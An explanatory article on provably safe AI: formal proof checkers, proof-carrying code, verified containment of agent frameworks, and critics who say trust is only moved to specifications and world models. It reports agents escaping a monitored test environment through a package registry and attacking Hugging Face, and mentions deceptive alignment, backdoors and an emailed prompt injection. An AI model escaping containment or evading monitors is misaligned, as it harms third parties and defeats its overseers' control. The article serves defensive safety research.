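# Safety from verifying an AI's outputs rather than trusting the AI

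## How a proof can be checked without trusting its author

Some AI safety researchers propose a way to use a powerful AI system that nobody has good reason to trust. People would accept an output, such as a program or a plan for running a machine, only if the system also supplied a mathematical proof that the output is safe. A small computer program, simple enough for people to inspect line by line, would check the proof. The AI is an untrusted generator, meaning that it produces both the output and the proof, and nobody assumes anything about its aims or honesty. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that this could work even with a hostile AI far more intelligent than people, since intelligence does not help anyone prove a falsehood. Other researchers doubt that the arrangement removes the need for trust, or that outputs with proofs attached would be useful enough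 to matter. Both sides take for granted older work in logic and computer science on how to check a proof without knowing who wrote it.

### Formal proofs and the programs that check them

A proof in a mathematics journal is written for experts and leaves out steps they can fill in, whereas a formal proof includes every step. The author writes a formal proof in an artificial language with a fixed grammar, and every line must be an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying a permitted rule to earlier lines. For example, one rule allows the line "B" once the lines "A" and "A implies B" have appeared. A program can check that a line obeys this rule just by comparing strings of symbols, whatever A and B mean. The list of rules is short. *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, by Barendregt and Wiedijk, presents standard logic in a single figure with fewer than twenty rules.

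A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. Most of the code is for convenience, such as searching for proof steps, storing libraries of earlier results and displaying formulas legibly. A much smaller part, called the proof checker or kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. A checker is sound if it accepts only valid proofs. A safety proof must establish a specification, which is a formal statement of what counts as safe or correct.

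*The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the teaching system Peano Lab, describes a complete proof checker for elementary arithmetic written in 234 lines of Python. The checker receives a proof as plain data and checks each step without assuming that any of it is correct. The system also keeps its own copy of the statement the user set out to prove, so that a faulty or dishonest prover can't substitute a valid proof of something easier. The developers test the checker by attacking it with forgeries. For example, Python lets an object define what it is equal to, so a forged piece of proof could pass as equal to any formula. The checker therefore rejects every object that is not of exactly the expected type.

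In 2026 an audit of Lambda Lab, a sibling system, found four defects that together let it announce a finished proof of Peirce's law, a formula of logic, when it had none. Lambda Lab had treated the report from its proof-building part as final, without an independent check.

### Why checking is easier than finding

In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, the mathematician N. G. de Bruijn compared a program that finds proofs to an automated professor and a program that checks them to an automated student. The professor's work is harder, but the professor can choose the topic, while the student must handle whatever the professor presents.

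In the same article, de Bruijn mentions the product 239 × 4649 = 1,111,111, which illustrates how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find it. Someone looking for the factors of 1,111,111 by trying the prime numbers in order will fail fifty-one times before reaching 239. If a stranger supplies the two factors, one multiplication confirms them, regardless of whether the stranger derived, guessed or stole them.

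The gap between finding and checking is far wider for proofs. A formal proof is a string of symbols, and Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the number of strings a searcher might have to consider grows exponentially with the length allowed, while the work of checking a proof grows only in proportion to its length. Their example is Metamath, a proof system with a verifier of about 300 lines of Python that can check proofs from all of standard mathematics.

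Finding a proof also differs from checking one in a way that faster computers cannot change. Provability in general is undecidable: no program can take an arbitrary mathematical statement and always report correctly whether a proof of it exists. But as Barendregt and Wiedijk stress, a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. A search for a proof may go on forever without ever establishing that none exists, while a check always ends. A checker can therefore be much simpler than the prover, which makes proof checking attractive for an AI that is cleverer than the people using it.

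### "A proof exists" and "no input ever causes harm"

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, use a distinction from logic to explain why a proof of safety does something that testing cannot. When a program can check any candidate answer to a problem in finitely many steps, logicians call a statement of the form "some candidate passes the check" Σ1 (sigma-one), and one of the form "every candidate passes" or "every candidate fails" Π1 (pi-one).

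"This sentence has a proof" is a Σ1 statement. The candidates are texts, the proof checker tests them, and one accepted text establishes the statement. "Some input makes this program do harm" is also Σ1, since one working attack establishes it. "No input ever makes this program do harm" is Π1. Even a million harmless inputs don't establish it, because the next one may cause harm.

An incident in July 2026 is an example of how testing can miss security flaws. OpenAI was running agents built on an unreleased model inside an isolated test environment that it had tested and validated. The agents escaped through the environment's package registry, the one component with limited internet access, by combining several previously unknown flaws. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test results were correct, but none of the tests covered the route the agents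 took.

Kang and Kim prove, under mild assumptions about what counts as harm, that any automatic attack search that eventually stops will report "nothing found" for infinitely many programs for which an attack exists. This holds even if the search is guided by an AI trained on every attack ever written. A better AI finds more of the existing attacks before the budget runs out, but a report of "nothing found" still does not guarantee that a program is safe from attack.

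Kang and Kim count a statement as either assured or not assured, which is stricter than ordinary engineering. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, allow that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This inference depends on future roads resembling the test roads, but a hostile AI would try to find conditions that nobody tested.

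Real computers are finite, so a tester could in principle check every state, and a check known to cover them all would be a proof. This is impractical because a memory of n bits has up to 2ⁿ states. At 300 bits, that already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, and real machines have billions of bits.

A safety proof can cover every case without checking them one by one. Undecidability rules out a single procedure that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe, but a particular program may still have a proof of safety. Such a proof is a finite text, so "this program has a safety proof" is a Σ1 statement, and the recipient can establish safety by running a checker on the proof once, which no amount of testing could do. Some safe programs have no proof in a given formal system, and others have proofs that nobody manages to find, so a recipient who insists on proofs will reject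 some safe programs along with dangerous ones.

### A tank that cannot overflow

A small example shows how a finite proof can cover infinitely many cases. A water tank with a capacity of 10 units starts empty. At each step a controller may add any amount up to 2 units, fractions included, but only when the level is at most 8. Nothing else adds or removes water. The specification is that the level never exceeds 10.

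Testing cannot settle this, because even the first step has infinitely many possible outcomes. The usual method of proof is to find an invariant, a property of the system's state that holds at the start, still holds after every step and rules out the harm. Here the invariant is x ≤ 10, where x is the level.

- **It is true at the start.** The tank is empty, so x = 0, and 0 ≤ 10.
- **Each step preserves it.** Suppose x ≤ 10 before the step. If x is above 8, the controller adds nothing and the level stays where it was. If x is at most 8, the controller adds some amount a of at most 2, and the new level x + a is at most 8 + 2 = 10.
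- **It rules out overflow.** An overflow would mean x > 10, which contradicts x ≤ 10.

The property holds in the one starting state, and each of the two kinds of step preserves it. By induction, these three checks prove that the property holds throughout every run, however long.

A proof checker would want each part in smaller pieces. The case in which the controller adds water might look like this:

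1. x ≤ 8 (the condition for adding water)
2. a ≤ 2 (the limit on one addition)
3. x + a ≤ 8 + 2 (from lines 1 and 2, by the rule for adding inequalities)
4. 8 + 2 = 10 (arithmetic)
5. x + a ≤ 10 (from lines 3 and 4, by substitution)

If the threshold is changed so that the controller may add water whenever the level is at most 9, line 1 becomes x ≤ 9 and line 3 becomes x + a ≤ 9 + 2. To reach line 5 as before, the proof would need 9 + 2 = 10 at line 4. An author who wanted the bad controller approved could write that and add any amount of persuasive commentary, but the checker does the sum and rejects the line. In this case the controller is in fact unsafe. It can add 2 units four times and then 1 unit, which brings the level to 9. It may then add 2 more, and the tank overflows at 11.

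But a system can be safe even if a proof of its safety fails. If the threshold stays at 9 but the controller can add only exactly 2 units or nothing, the level in an empty tank can rise through 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 10, where the controller has to stop, so the tank never overflows. The proof with the invariant x ≤ 10 still fails at the same line as before, because that invariant allows a level of 9. The proof works with a stronger invariant, that x is an even whole number and x ≤ 10. An even number that is at most 9 is at most 8, so adding 2 gives an even number that is at most 10.

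Finding the invariant (here, "even") takes ingenuity, and in real systems it can be very hard. Once the invariant is written down, checking it is routine.

Tests can also miss an unsafe controller. One of the two versions with threshold 9 is unsafe, but a tester who started from an empty tank and always added the full 2 units would never see an overflow with either.

### From Automath to proof-carrying code

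De Bruijn began work at Eindhoven around 1966 on what became Automath, a language in which people could write mathematics for a computer to verify. In the early 1970s L. S. van Benthem Jutting translated Edmund Landau's textbook *Grundlagen der Analysis* into Automath, and the system checked the whole book.

This work led to what Barendregt and Wiedijk call the de Bruijn criterion, which a proof assistant meets if a small independent program can check its proofs. The formal proof may run to megabytes, but a program that only checks whether each step follows the rules can stay short, and a person who doubts the result can use a different checker. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, points out that somebody who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker, and then has to trust only that program and the underlying logic. De Bruijn saw no way to an absolute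 guarantee, because hardware, operating systems and compilers can all fail, but he did see a large improvement on people doing the same mechanical checking. He also had little interest in using a system to establish its own reliability, and wrote that if a story leaves us in doubt, we should look for support from a different person, however sure the storyteller claims to be.

Robin Milner reached a similar separation by another route. His first proof checker, built at Stanford in 1972 and named LCF after the logic it handled, stored its proofs in full, and they filled the machine's memory. According to Gordon's *From LCF to HOL*, Milner decided that the successor at Edinburgh would keep only the theorems and discard the steps. To prevent a program from producing a "theorem" with no proof, he made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming language. The only ready-made values of this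 type are axioms, and only the rules of inference can produce new ones. Anyone can write a proof-search program on top, and even if it is full of bugs or tricks, it can produce a theorem only by proving it. Isabelle descends from this design.

The two designs require trust in slightly different things. With LCF, as Paulson notes, a sceptic has to trust the kernel, because the system produces no certificate that someone else could check later. Lean and Rocq do produce such certificates. This looks like an advantage for proofs from an untrusted AI, because the recipient can run the same proof through a second checker written by a different programmer, and a forgery would have to exploit a flaw in both. Paulson would add that people should also be able to read the proof, since a reader may notice a wrong definition that no checker can detect.

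The proofs discussed so far were about mathematics and came mostly from people who meant well. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, applied the method to code from strangers. Their example was the packet filter, a small program that inspects each message arriving from a network and decides whether to pass it to an application. Filters run fastest inside the core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious one could corrupt everything else. Necula and Lee's solution is called proof-carrying code.

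1. The host computer's designers publish a safety policy. For packet filters it allowed reading only from the message and a small scratch area, writing only to the scratch area, and jumping only forward in the code, so that every filter finishes.
2. The stranger writes the filter. A fixed procedure turns its instructions into a logical formula which, if true, guarantees that the code obeys the policy. The stranger proves the formula and attaches the proof.
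3. The host computes the formula afresh from the code it has actually received, and checks that the attached proof is a proof of that formula.
4. If the check succeeds, the host runs the filter at full speed with no further supervision.

Because of the third step, the host doesn't need a signature or any knowledge of the sender. If someone alters the code in transit, the formula will almost certainly change and the old proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code also obeys the policy, so the tampering has caused none of the harm the policy was meant to prevent.

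Necula and Lee wrote four filters of 8 to 47 machine instructions each. Their theorem prover, which they admitted was a toy, took about 5 to 10 seconds to find a proof when it needed no human help. A checker of about five pages of C code could then check a proof in 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds, thousands of times faster. The filters also ran roughly ten times faster than the standard ones of the time, which the operating system had to interpret and check instruction by instruction.

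The four filters were tiny and had no loops. Necula and Lee also tried the method on programs with loops, and Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) works through one in detail, a routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The argument is almost the same as the one for the tank. The stranger supplies an invariant for each loop, and the formula requires that the invariant hold on entry, that each pass through the loop preserve it, and that it yield the promised result at the end. The host does not have to trust the invariant, because a wrong one makes the formula impossible to prove. Finding invariants is very difficult in general, and Necula thought it unlikely that proving programs safe in this way would scale to programs of realistic size. He had more hope for compilers that would produce the proofs as they translated the code. A quarter of a century later, Tegmark and Omohundro put their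 hope in AI that can find proofs too complex for people.

Proof-carrying code dealt with harm inside a computer, which could be defined using a simplified mathematical description of the processor. An advanced AI's outputs may affect power stations or patients, so proving those outputs safe requires a description of the power stations or patients too. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name "guaranteed safe AI" for proposals with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the output meets the specification according to the world model, ideally with a formal proof, though weaker guarantees such as an upper limit on the probability of harm also count. Without a world model, a proof can cover only the AI's outputs, not their effects. In the tank example, the specification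 is x ≤ 10, the verifier is the proof checker, and the world model is the assumption that the level rises only by what the controller adds. If rain can get in through the lid, that assumption is false, and the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

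## The case for relying on the checker instead of the AI

Most AI safety work tries to improve the AI itself. Developers train a model to do what people intend, a goal that researchers call alignment, and then test whether the training worked. Tegmark and Omohundro think this is valuable but not enough, partly because a careful developer cannot control what others do. They cite a language model from Meta whose parameters leaked within a week of its release to academics, and an open model that an anonymous hacker altered to pursue the goal of destroying humanity. A proof requirement would work for such systems too, because people can check a safety proof "independent of the alignment status of the AGIs which generated them". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.)

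Omohundro considers trustworthy AI good to have but a mistake to depend on at all. Untrusted AIs can do much of the work, including designing the safeguards, if people require a formal proof with every design and program. The first rules these designs and programs have to satisfy could be machine-checkable versions of existing rules, such as those for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens.

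In the scheme that Tegmark and Omohundro describe, people write the specification with help from AI. The AI discovers the algorithm, writes the code and finds the proof. It may write anything except the proof checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software people finally run will usually not be a neural network, because a network's inner workings are too messy to verify. Instead, the network discovers things and turns them into ordinary code.

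Tegmark (2025) explains this with an analogy in the short talk *Provably Safe AI*. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station, people would ask for the code and verify it rather than put Bengio on board to steer. Tegmark reported that AI models given only a specification had produced code with a valid proof in 82% of tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. When the code already existed and the AI only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

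Tegmark also conjectures that the share of its knowledge a network can express as code grows with its intelligence. Cats can't code at all, and people can write down a modest part of what they know. The 2023 paper points out that an AI may therefore need to reach human level before it can do this well, and by then it may be too late. The paper's alternative is for a second AI to study the first one's network from outside and extract the algorithms.

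Dalrymple and colleagues likewise say that the guarantee does not depend on how developers made the AI or on whether anyone can interpret it. They add that a certificate anybody can check is politically useful to parties that distrust each other, and note that states ratified several nuclear treaties largely because each could verify what the others were doing. The British research agency ARIA took up the idea in a programme that Dalrymple led. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*, the original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". The programme has since shifted towards tools and applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page.

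### The formal argument

Let x be the AI's output, p the text it offers as a proof, S the specification and M the world model. The argument has four steps.

1. The recipient writes down the statement "x satisfies S in M", using the recipient's own copies of S and M.
2. The checker accepts p as a proof of that statement.
3. The checker is sound, so p really is a proof of it.
4. The logic does not prove false statements of this kind, so x satisfies S in M.

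None of these steps involves the AI. Soundness covers every possible x and p, so it doesn't matter whether they come from an honest AI, a hostile one or a random number generator. Kang and Kim prove more generally that when any program proposes candidates to a sound checker, every "yes" from the checker is correct, however bad the program is.

Kang and Kim show that, for safety statements, step 4 requires only that the logic be consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Suppose the logic proved "no input ever makes this program do harm" and the statement were false. Then some input would cause harm after some number of steps. Running the program that far would confirm the harm, and a logic that includes basic arithmetic can turn the record of such a run into a proof. The logic would then prove both that no input causes harm and that one does, so it would be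 inconsistent.

A hostile AI can still refuse to produce anything, or choose among the outputs that would pass. In the water tank example, a controller that never adds any water satisfies the specification x ≤ 10. An owner who also wants water in the tank has to put that in the specification.

### Why deception does not help the AI

Testing uses an AI's past behaviour to predict its future behaviour, and the prediction fails if the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test. Dalrymple and colleagues say this is one reason tests struggle to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system detects features found only in the test environment and behaves well there to pass. More tests of the same kind don't help, because the system passes those too. They also mention that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing its trigger.

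With a proof, the checker examines the same object that people will use. If x is a program, the proof covers every input it could ever receive, including any that would reveal that the test is over. An AI that hides a trap in x gains nothing by seeming trustworthy. If the trap violates S, no valid proof exists, so the checker will reject whatever the AI submits. If the trap does not violate S, then S permits something harmful, and the fault lies with whoever wrote S.

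Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that only proof is enough, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have finitely many states, they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. This is right in principle, because a complete check of a finite machine's states is itself a proof. In practice, such a proof may be far too long for anyone to write or check, so a system that nobody ever manages to prove safe may still have no flaw for an AI to find.

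### The premises

The formal argument ends with "x satisfies S in M". To conclude that the arrangement makes a powerful AI both safe and useful, its supporters need five premises:

1. The checker is sound and its logic is consistent.
2. The specification and the world model are adequate, so that an output which satisfies S in M is also safe in reality.
3. The AI's outputs reach the world only through the checker.
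4. The AI can find proofs for the kinds of output that people want.
5. Outputs that come with proofs are worth having.

If the checker is unsound, the specification or world model is wrong, or the AI can act without going through the checker, the AI may do harm even if the checker accepts its output. If proofs are too hard to find, or cover nothing that people need, the checker rejects every useful output. This does no direct damage, but it gives people a reason to use AI without the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would address this through regulation. All makers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to ensure that it runs only code that carries a proof, just as drug companies have to satisfy a regulator before they sell a drug.

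They would also put the check into hardware because of the third premise. An AI might persuade, bribe or blackmail the people who guard a dangerous facility, so they want tamper-resistant chips to control the equipment and to erase their cryptographic keys if anyone interferes with them. In their example, terrorists use an AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and release it from drones. The DNA synthesiser, the drones and the chips running the AI would each need a proof of safety to operate, so the terrorists would have to defeat several independent checks. Dalrymple and colleagues compare their scheme with older proposals to "box" an AI by restricting its channels of communication. Their scheme restricts content instead, letting out only what the verifier has approved.

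Whether an AI can find the proofs depends partly on how much people ask for. Any fixed set of sound rules will reject some safe outputs, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that such an output need be only slightly longer than the program that applies the rules. If only finite machines are considered, a checker can always give the right verdict, but it needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some plans of m bits. Within these limits, an AI could still design its outputs to be easy to prove safe. Kang and Kim recommend this approach, in which a system is built to have a safety proof before deployment instead of having one added afterwards.

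Designing for proof also allows an AI to divide the work. Tegmark and Omohundro observe that if finding a proof of length 2n means searching about 2²ⁿ possibilities, splitting it into two independent halves reduces the search to 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million possibilities instead of a trillion. Programmers already divide large programs into parts they can reason about separately, which gives some reason to expect that proofs about programs can be divided too.

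The rule that an AI may not write the checker may be stricter than necessary. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, including new checkers, and people reviewed only the specifications. Each new checker needed a proof of soundness, which established verification tools checked. The new checkers examine the answers of solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of constraints. When a solver reports that no solution exists, for example that there is no way to attack a computer system, people have nothing to test. Philipp's system therefore accepts such a report only if the solver supplies a certificate that a checker can verify step by step. It has certified all 3,726 such reports from one set of programs.

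Every result in Philipp's project comes with a list of what people still have to trust, including the kernel of the proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers, the code that reads input files and the human review of specifications. Even the least interesting items can matter. In an early version, swapping two exit commands produced a checker that still passed verification but printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. When Philipp planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the unverified tools that enforced the project's rules let some through in six places, which Philipp then fixed.

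### Proving the surrounding software safe

An AI agent acts through tools such as file access and web requests, and may take thousands of actions. People can prove once that the software between the agent and the world blocks every forbidden action, so the AI doesn't have to supply a proof for each action it takes. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this for agent frameworks, the programs that receive a model's output and carry out the action it requests.

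The AI is represented as a procedure with no content. The verification software has only the procedure's return type, Action, which covers every request that the framework understands, so a proof must hold for every possible value at each step. Such a proof covers a well-meaning model, a scheming one and any more capable successor, as long as they act through the same interface.

The theorem relates two descriptions of the framework: an abstract model, which sets out safe behaviour in simple terms, and a concrete model of how the framework operates. In both, an action a takes the framework from a state s to a state s′ and produces an event e, such as reading a file. If the framework refuses an action, the event has no effect. A policy Π(s, a, e, s′) determines whether a step is acceptable. The theorem has two assumptions:

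- **Abstract safety.** Whatever sequence of actions arrives, every step of the abstract model satisfies its policy.
- **Refinement.** The two models start in matching states, and every concrete step has a matching abstract step with the same action. If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the concrete step satisfies the concrete policy.

Every step of the concrete model therefore satisfies its policy, whatever AI chooses the actions. In any run of the framework, the starting states match and each concrete step has an abstract counterpart with the same action, so by induction the whole run has an abstract copy with the same sequence of actions. The abstract model is safe for every sequence of actions, so each abstract step satisfies its policy, and so does its concrete counterpart.

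Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework whose interface has four kinds of action. They proved that it reads files only inside a designated workspace, calls only tools on an approved list and never exceeds a fixed number of steps. The verifier took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds for each path through the program.

The theorem is about events in a model. To apply it to the real world, Moon and Varshney assume what they call effect exclusivity, which means that every external effect available to the agent passes through the framework's interface and corresponds to an event in the model. If the agent can exploit a bug in the operating system or open a network connection that the model leaves out, the theorem does not apply to the effects it produces that way.

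At the time of the July 2026 breach, OpenAI had no proof about its test environment and relied on a monitor. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor confines a program only if every way out passes through it, and the package registry was a way out that did not. If there are few enough routes to list, engineers can compare the list with the deployed system. Otherwise, "every route passes through the monitor" is another claim about unlimited cases and needs its own proof.

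After verification, people who rely on Moon and Varshney's guarantee still have to trust the following:

- the policy itself
- the definitions that match abstract states and events to concrete ones
- effect exclusivity
- the code that turns the model's raw output into a value of type Action
- the Dafny verifier and compiler

Everything on the list is ordinary software or a human decision. The list does not include the AI, its training, its prompts or its strategy. Moon and Varshney stress that nothing on it becomes less reliable as the AI becomes more capable. This is true of the proof, but a more capable AI is also better at finding gaps in effect exclusivity, so they recommend an ordinary sandbox as a second barrier.

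The strength of the guarantee also depends on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is to run any command the agent likes, a proof that the agent uses only permitted actions guarantees very little. Such a policy also can't forbid lying or manipulation, because its rules don't cover the meaning of the agent's words.

### Proving each action as it comes

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) objects to frameworks that block forbidden actions because whoever writes the rules must foresee every situation in which a permitted action could do harm. Defining a car crash is easy, but listing all the situations in which braking would lead to one is much harder. The paper instead requires the agent to supply a proof, as in proof-carrying code, but for one action at a time. The parties agree on a contract, a set of conditions that must hold at every moment.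 Whenever the agent wants to use a tool, it must prove that the conditions will continue to hold. A program called the Airlock works out exactly what must be proved, checks the agent's proof and runs the tool only if the proof is valid.

The contract comes with a model of each tool, which describes the states the system might pass through while the tool runs. The agent has to prove that all these states satisfy the conditions, for every starting state compatible with what it can see. It also has to prove that the model allows at least one state. Otherwise a call the model didn't cover would pass automatically, since it would have no modelled states that could break the conditions.

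Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a family whose software hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the consulate and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent cannot prove that the booking meets the rules, and the Airlock rejects it. The agent requests a rating and receives a 5, and a second request returns the same score. Later the agent tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock blocks both actions without detecting the conflict of interest or the trick in the email.

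Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold from the moment the contract starts until it closes, for any sequence of requests and supposed proofs. They assume that the checker is sound, that the models of the tools cover everything the tools can do, that the Airlock's routine starts the contract in an acceptable state and keeps it in one between calls, and that the Airlock runs as designed. None of these assumptions concerns the agent, but some concern the outside world, where a hotel or a bank may behave in ways that the model of the tool leaves out. The hotel ratings also come from an AI model that both parties chose in advance and agreed to treat as correct, so the proof guarantees that the recorded rating is at least 7 but not that the hotel is good.

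*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same division of labour on energy systems, but simulated each step instead of formally proving it safe. A trusted solver can already operate a household battery safely, but consulting it at every step takes time. In the paper's system, an untrusted AI drafts several actions ahead, and a verifier cuts the draft off at the first action that would break a constraint. The system then carries out as much of the remaining draft as it can within a limit on estimated extra cost. If nothing is left, the solver chooses the next action.

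One language model with 12 billion parameters broke the constraints in 98% of trials when its actions ran directly, and in none when they went through the verifier. The researchers also built an adversary that knew the entire system and replanned at every step to cause a violation. It never succeeded, though the solver had to make every decision and the AI saved no time. The design guarantees that there are no violations, because the system carries out only actions that the verifier has approved.

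The experiments are more informative about usefulness. On the larger problem of scheduling power stations, a general-purpose language model with no special training made the system two to three times as fast, depending on the method of averaging, at an extra cost of 2.1%. But the guarantee requires a trusted solver that always has a safe action available, so the method speeds up work that people could already do safely and doesn't help with problems that only the untrusted AI can solve.

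## The objection that trust is moved, not removed

Critics of guaranteed safe AI mostly grant that a proof checker can check proofs correctly. They object that somebody still has to show that the mathematics describes the real system, and that this was always the hard part. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that supporters haven't solved the safety problem but have "just moved it around a bit". They now have to convince people that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound.

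Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and likes formal verification as one tool among several. The talk separates four levels. In the water tank example, these are the property people care about (the tank must not overflow), the specification (x ≤ 10), the implementation (the controller's program) and reality (a pump, some pipes and some water). Errors can arise between any two neighbouring levels. A proof rules out errors between the implementation and the specification, but according to *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025), it gives no assurance between the specification and the world.

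Suppose the world model has the pump adding at most 2 units per step, but a worn valve sometimes lets in 3. The level rises through 2, 4 and 6 to 8, where the controller correctly follows its rule and allows one more addition. The valve lets in 3 units, and the tank overflows at 11. The proof is still valid, because "a ≤ 2" was an assumption and the checker can't compare it with the real valve. A quick trial might also miss the fault, because if the valve let in 3 units every time, the level would go 3, 6, 9 and stop without overflowing.

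Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (August 2024) argues that nobody can get such assumptions right for the dangers people worry about most. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules that a prover could use to derive what will happen. Even with the rules, the prover would need data about the starting state that nobody can collect. Dickson's example is the question of whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of a living cell covered 20 minutes in the life of a very simple one, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A multi-year project at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes.

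Dickson also looks at what engineers have proved about machines. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars, engineers verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about four fifths of that risk.

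### Four conditions that a safety proof does not establish

Kang and Kim support proofs of safety, but they agree that the risk moves, and they say where it goes. An accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe only if four conditions hold:

1. The checker is sound. Otherwise the text it accepted may not be a proof.
2. The logic is consistent. Otherwise a statement with a valid proof may be false.
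3. The definitions are adequate. Otherwise the system may satisfy the formal statement of safety without being safe in the sense people meant.
4. The model fits the deployed system. Otherwise the real system may do something that the model cannot.

The proof depends on all four without establishing any of them. AI systems have already found bugs in widely used checkers, so even the checker's soundness is uncertain.

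Mathematicians also rely on the first three conditions, and treat them as shared background instead of re-examining them for each theorem. Only people who deploy a system need the model to match it, and an adversary can attack that condition directly by experimenting on the real system. Kang and Kim think this condition failed in OpenAI's July 2026 breach. The tests treated the package registry as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. If OpenAI had proved its test environment safe using the same model of the registry, the proof would have been valid and the agents would still have escaped.

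Further proof cannot fix this. Within the logic, "x stands for the water level" is a definition, and nobody can derive from it whether x matches the water level in the real tank, so somebody has to check the tank.

### Why people have to take consistency on trust

The consistency of the logic looks like something a mathematician could prove once and for all. Call the logic T. Texts can be coded as numbers, so a T that includes basic arithmetic can express the claim that no text is a proof in T of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that T cannot prove this claim, unless T is inconsistent. In outline, the argument goes like this:

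1. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G that is equivalent, in T, to "G has no proof in T".
2. Suppose T proved G. The proof would be a finite text that T can check by arithmetic, so T would also prove "G has a proof", which amounts to the negation of G. T would then be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, G has no proof.
3. This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside T. T therefore proves "if T is consistent, then G has no proof", which amounts to "if T is consistent, then G".
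4. If T also proved "T is consistent", it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Such a proof would give no reason to trust T anyway, since an inconsistent logic proves every statement, including its own consistency. A stronger logic can prove that T is consistent, but then people have to trust the stronger logic, and so on without end.

Kang and Kim still regard this as a good trade. Each new program comes with a new, unexamined claim that it is safe, whereas all proofs in T rely on the single claim that T is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. This is probably the least worrying of the four conditions in practice, because to exploit it an AI would have to find a contradiction in the foundations of mathematics, which is much harder than noticing a worn valve in the tank.

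### Where bugs turn up in proved software

In software, people can check how often the unproved conditions fail. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) tested lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean without human help. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte (1024³ bytes) and then decompressing the result returns the original data.

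Gopinathan removed the theorems and documentation so that the AI agent testing the code would not detect that it came with proofs and give up early. The agent attacked the program over a weekend. Sixteen fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of odd inputs, ran it about 105 million times in 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. A 64-bit computer does this sum modulo 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the total wraps round to 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes and then reads up to n bytes into them, overwriting whatever comes next in memory. A specially made 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug, which affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

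The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files. This part reads the size of the contents from the file's header and tries to allocate that much memory without checking it against the actual size of the file. A tiny file whose header lists a size of several exabytes therefore crashes the program. Nobody had proved anything about this part or written down what it should do.

The bugs were outside the proved part, in two of the places on Kang and Kim's list. The runtime did not behave as the mathematical model of a Lean program assumes, and nobody had specified how the program should treat a header containing false information. Gopinathan mentions a similar result from 2011, when researchers tested CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness. They found bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified optimisation passes.

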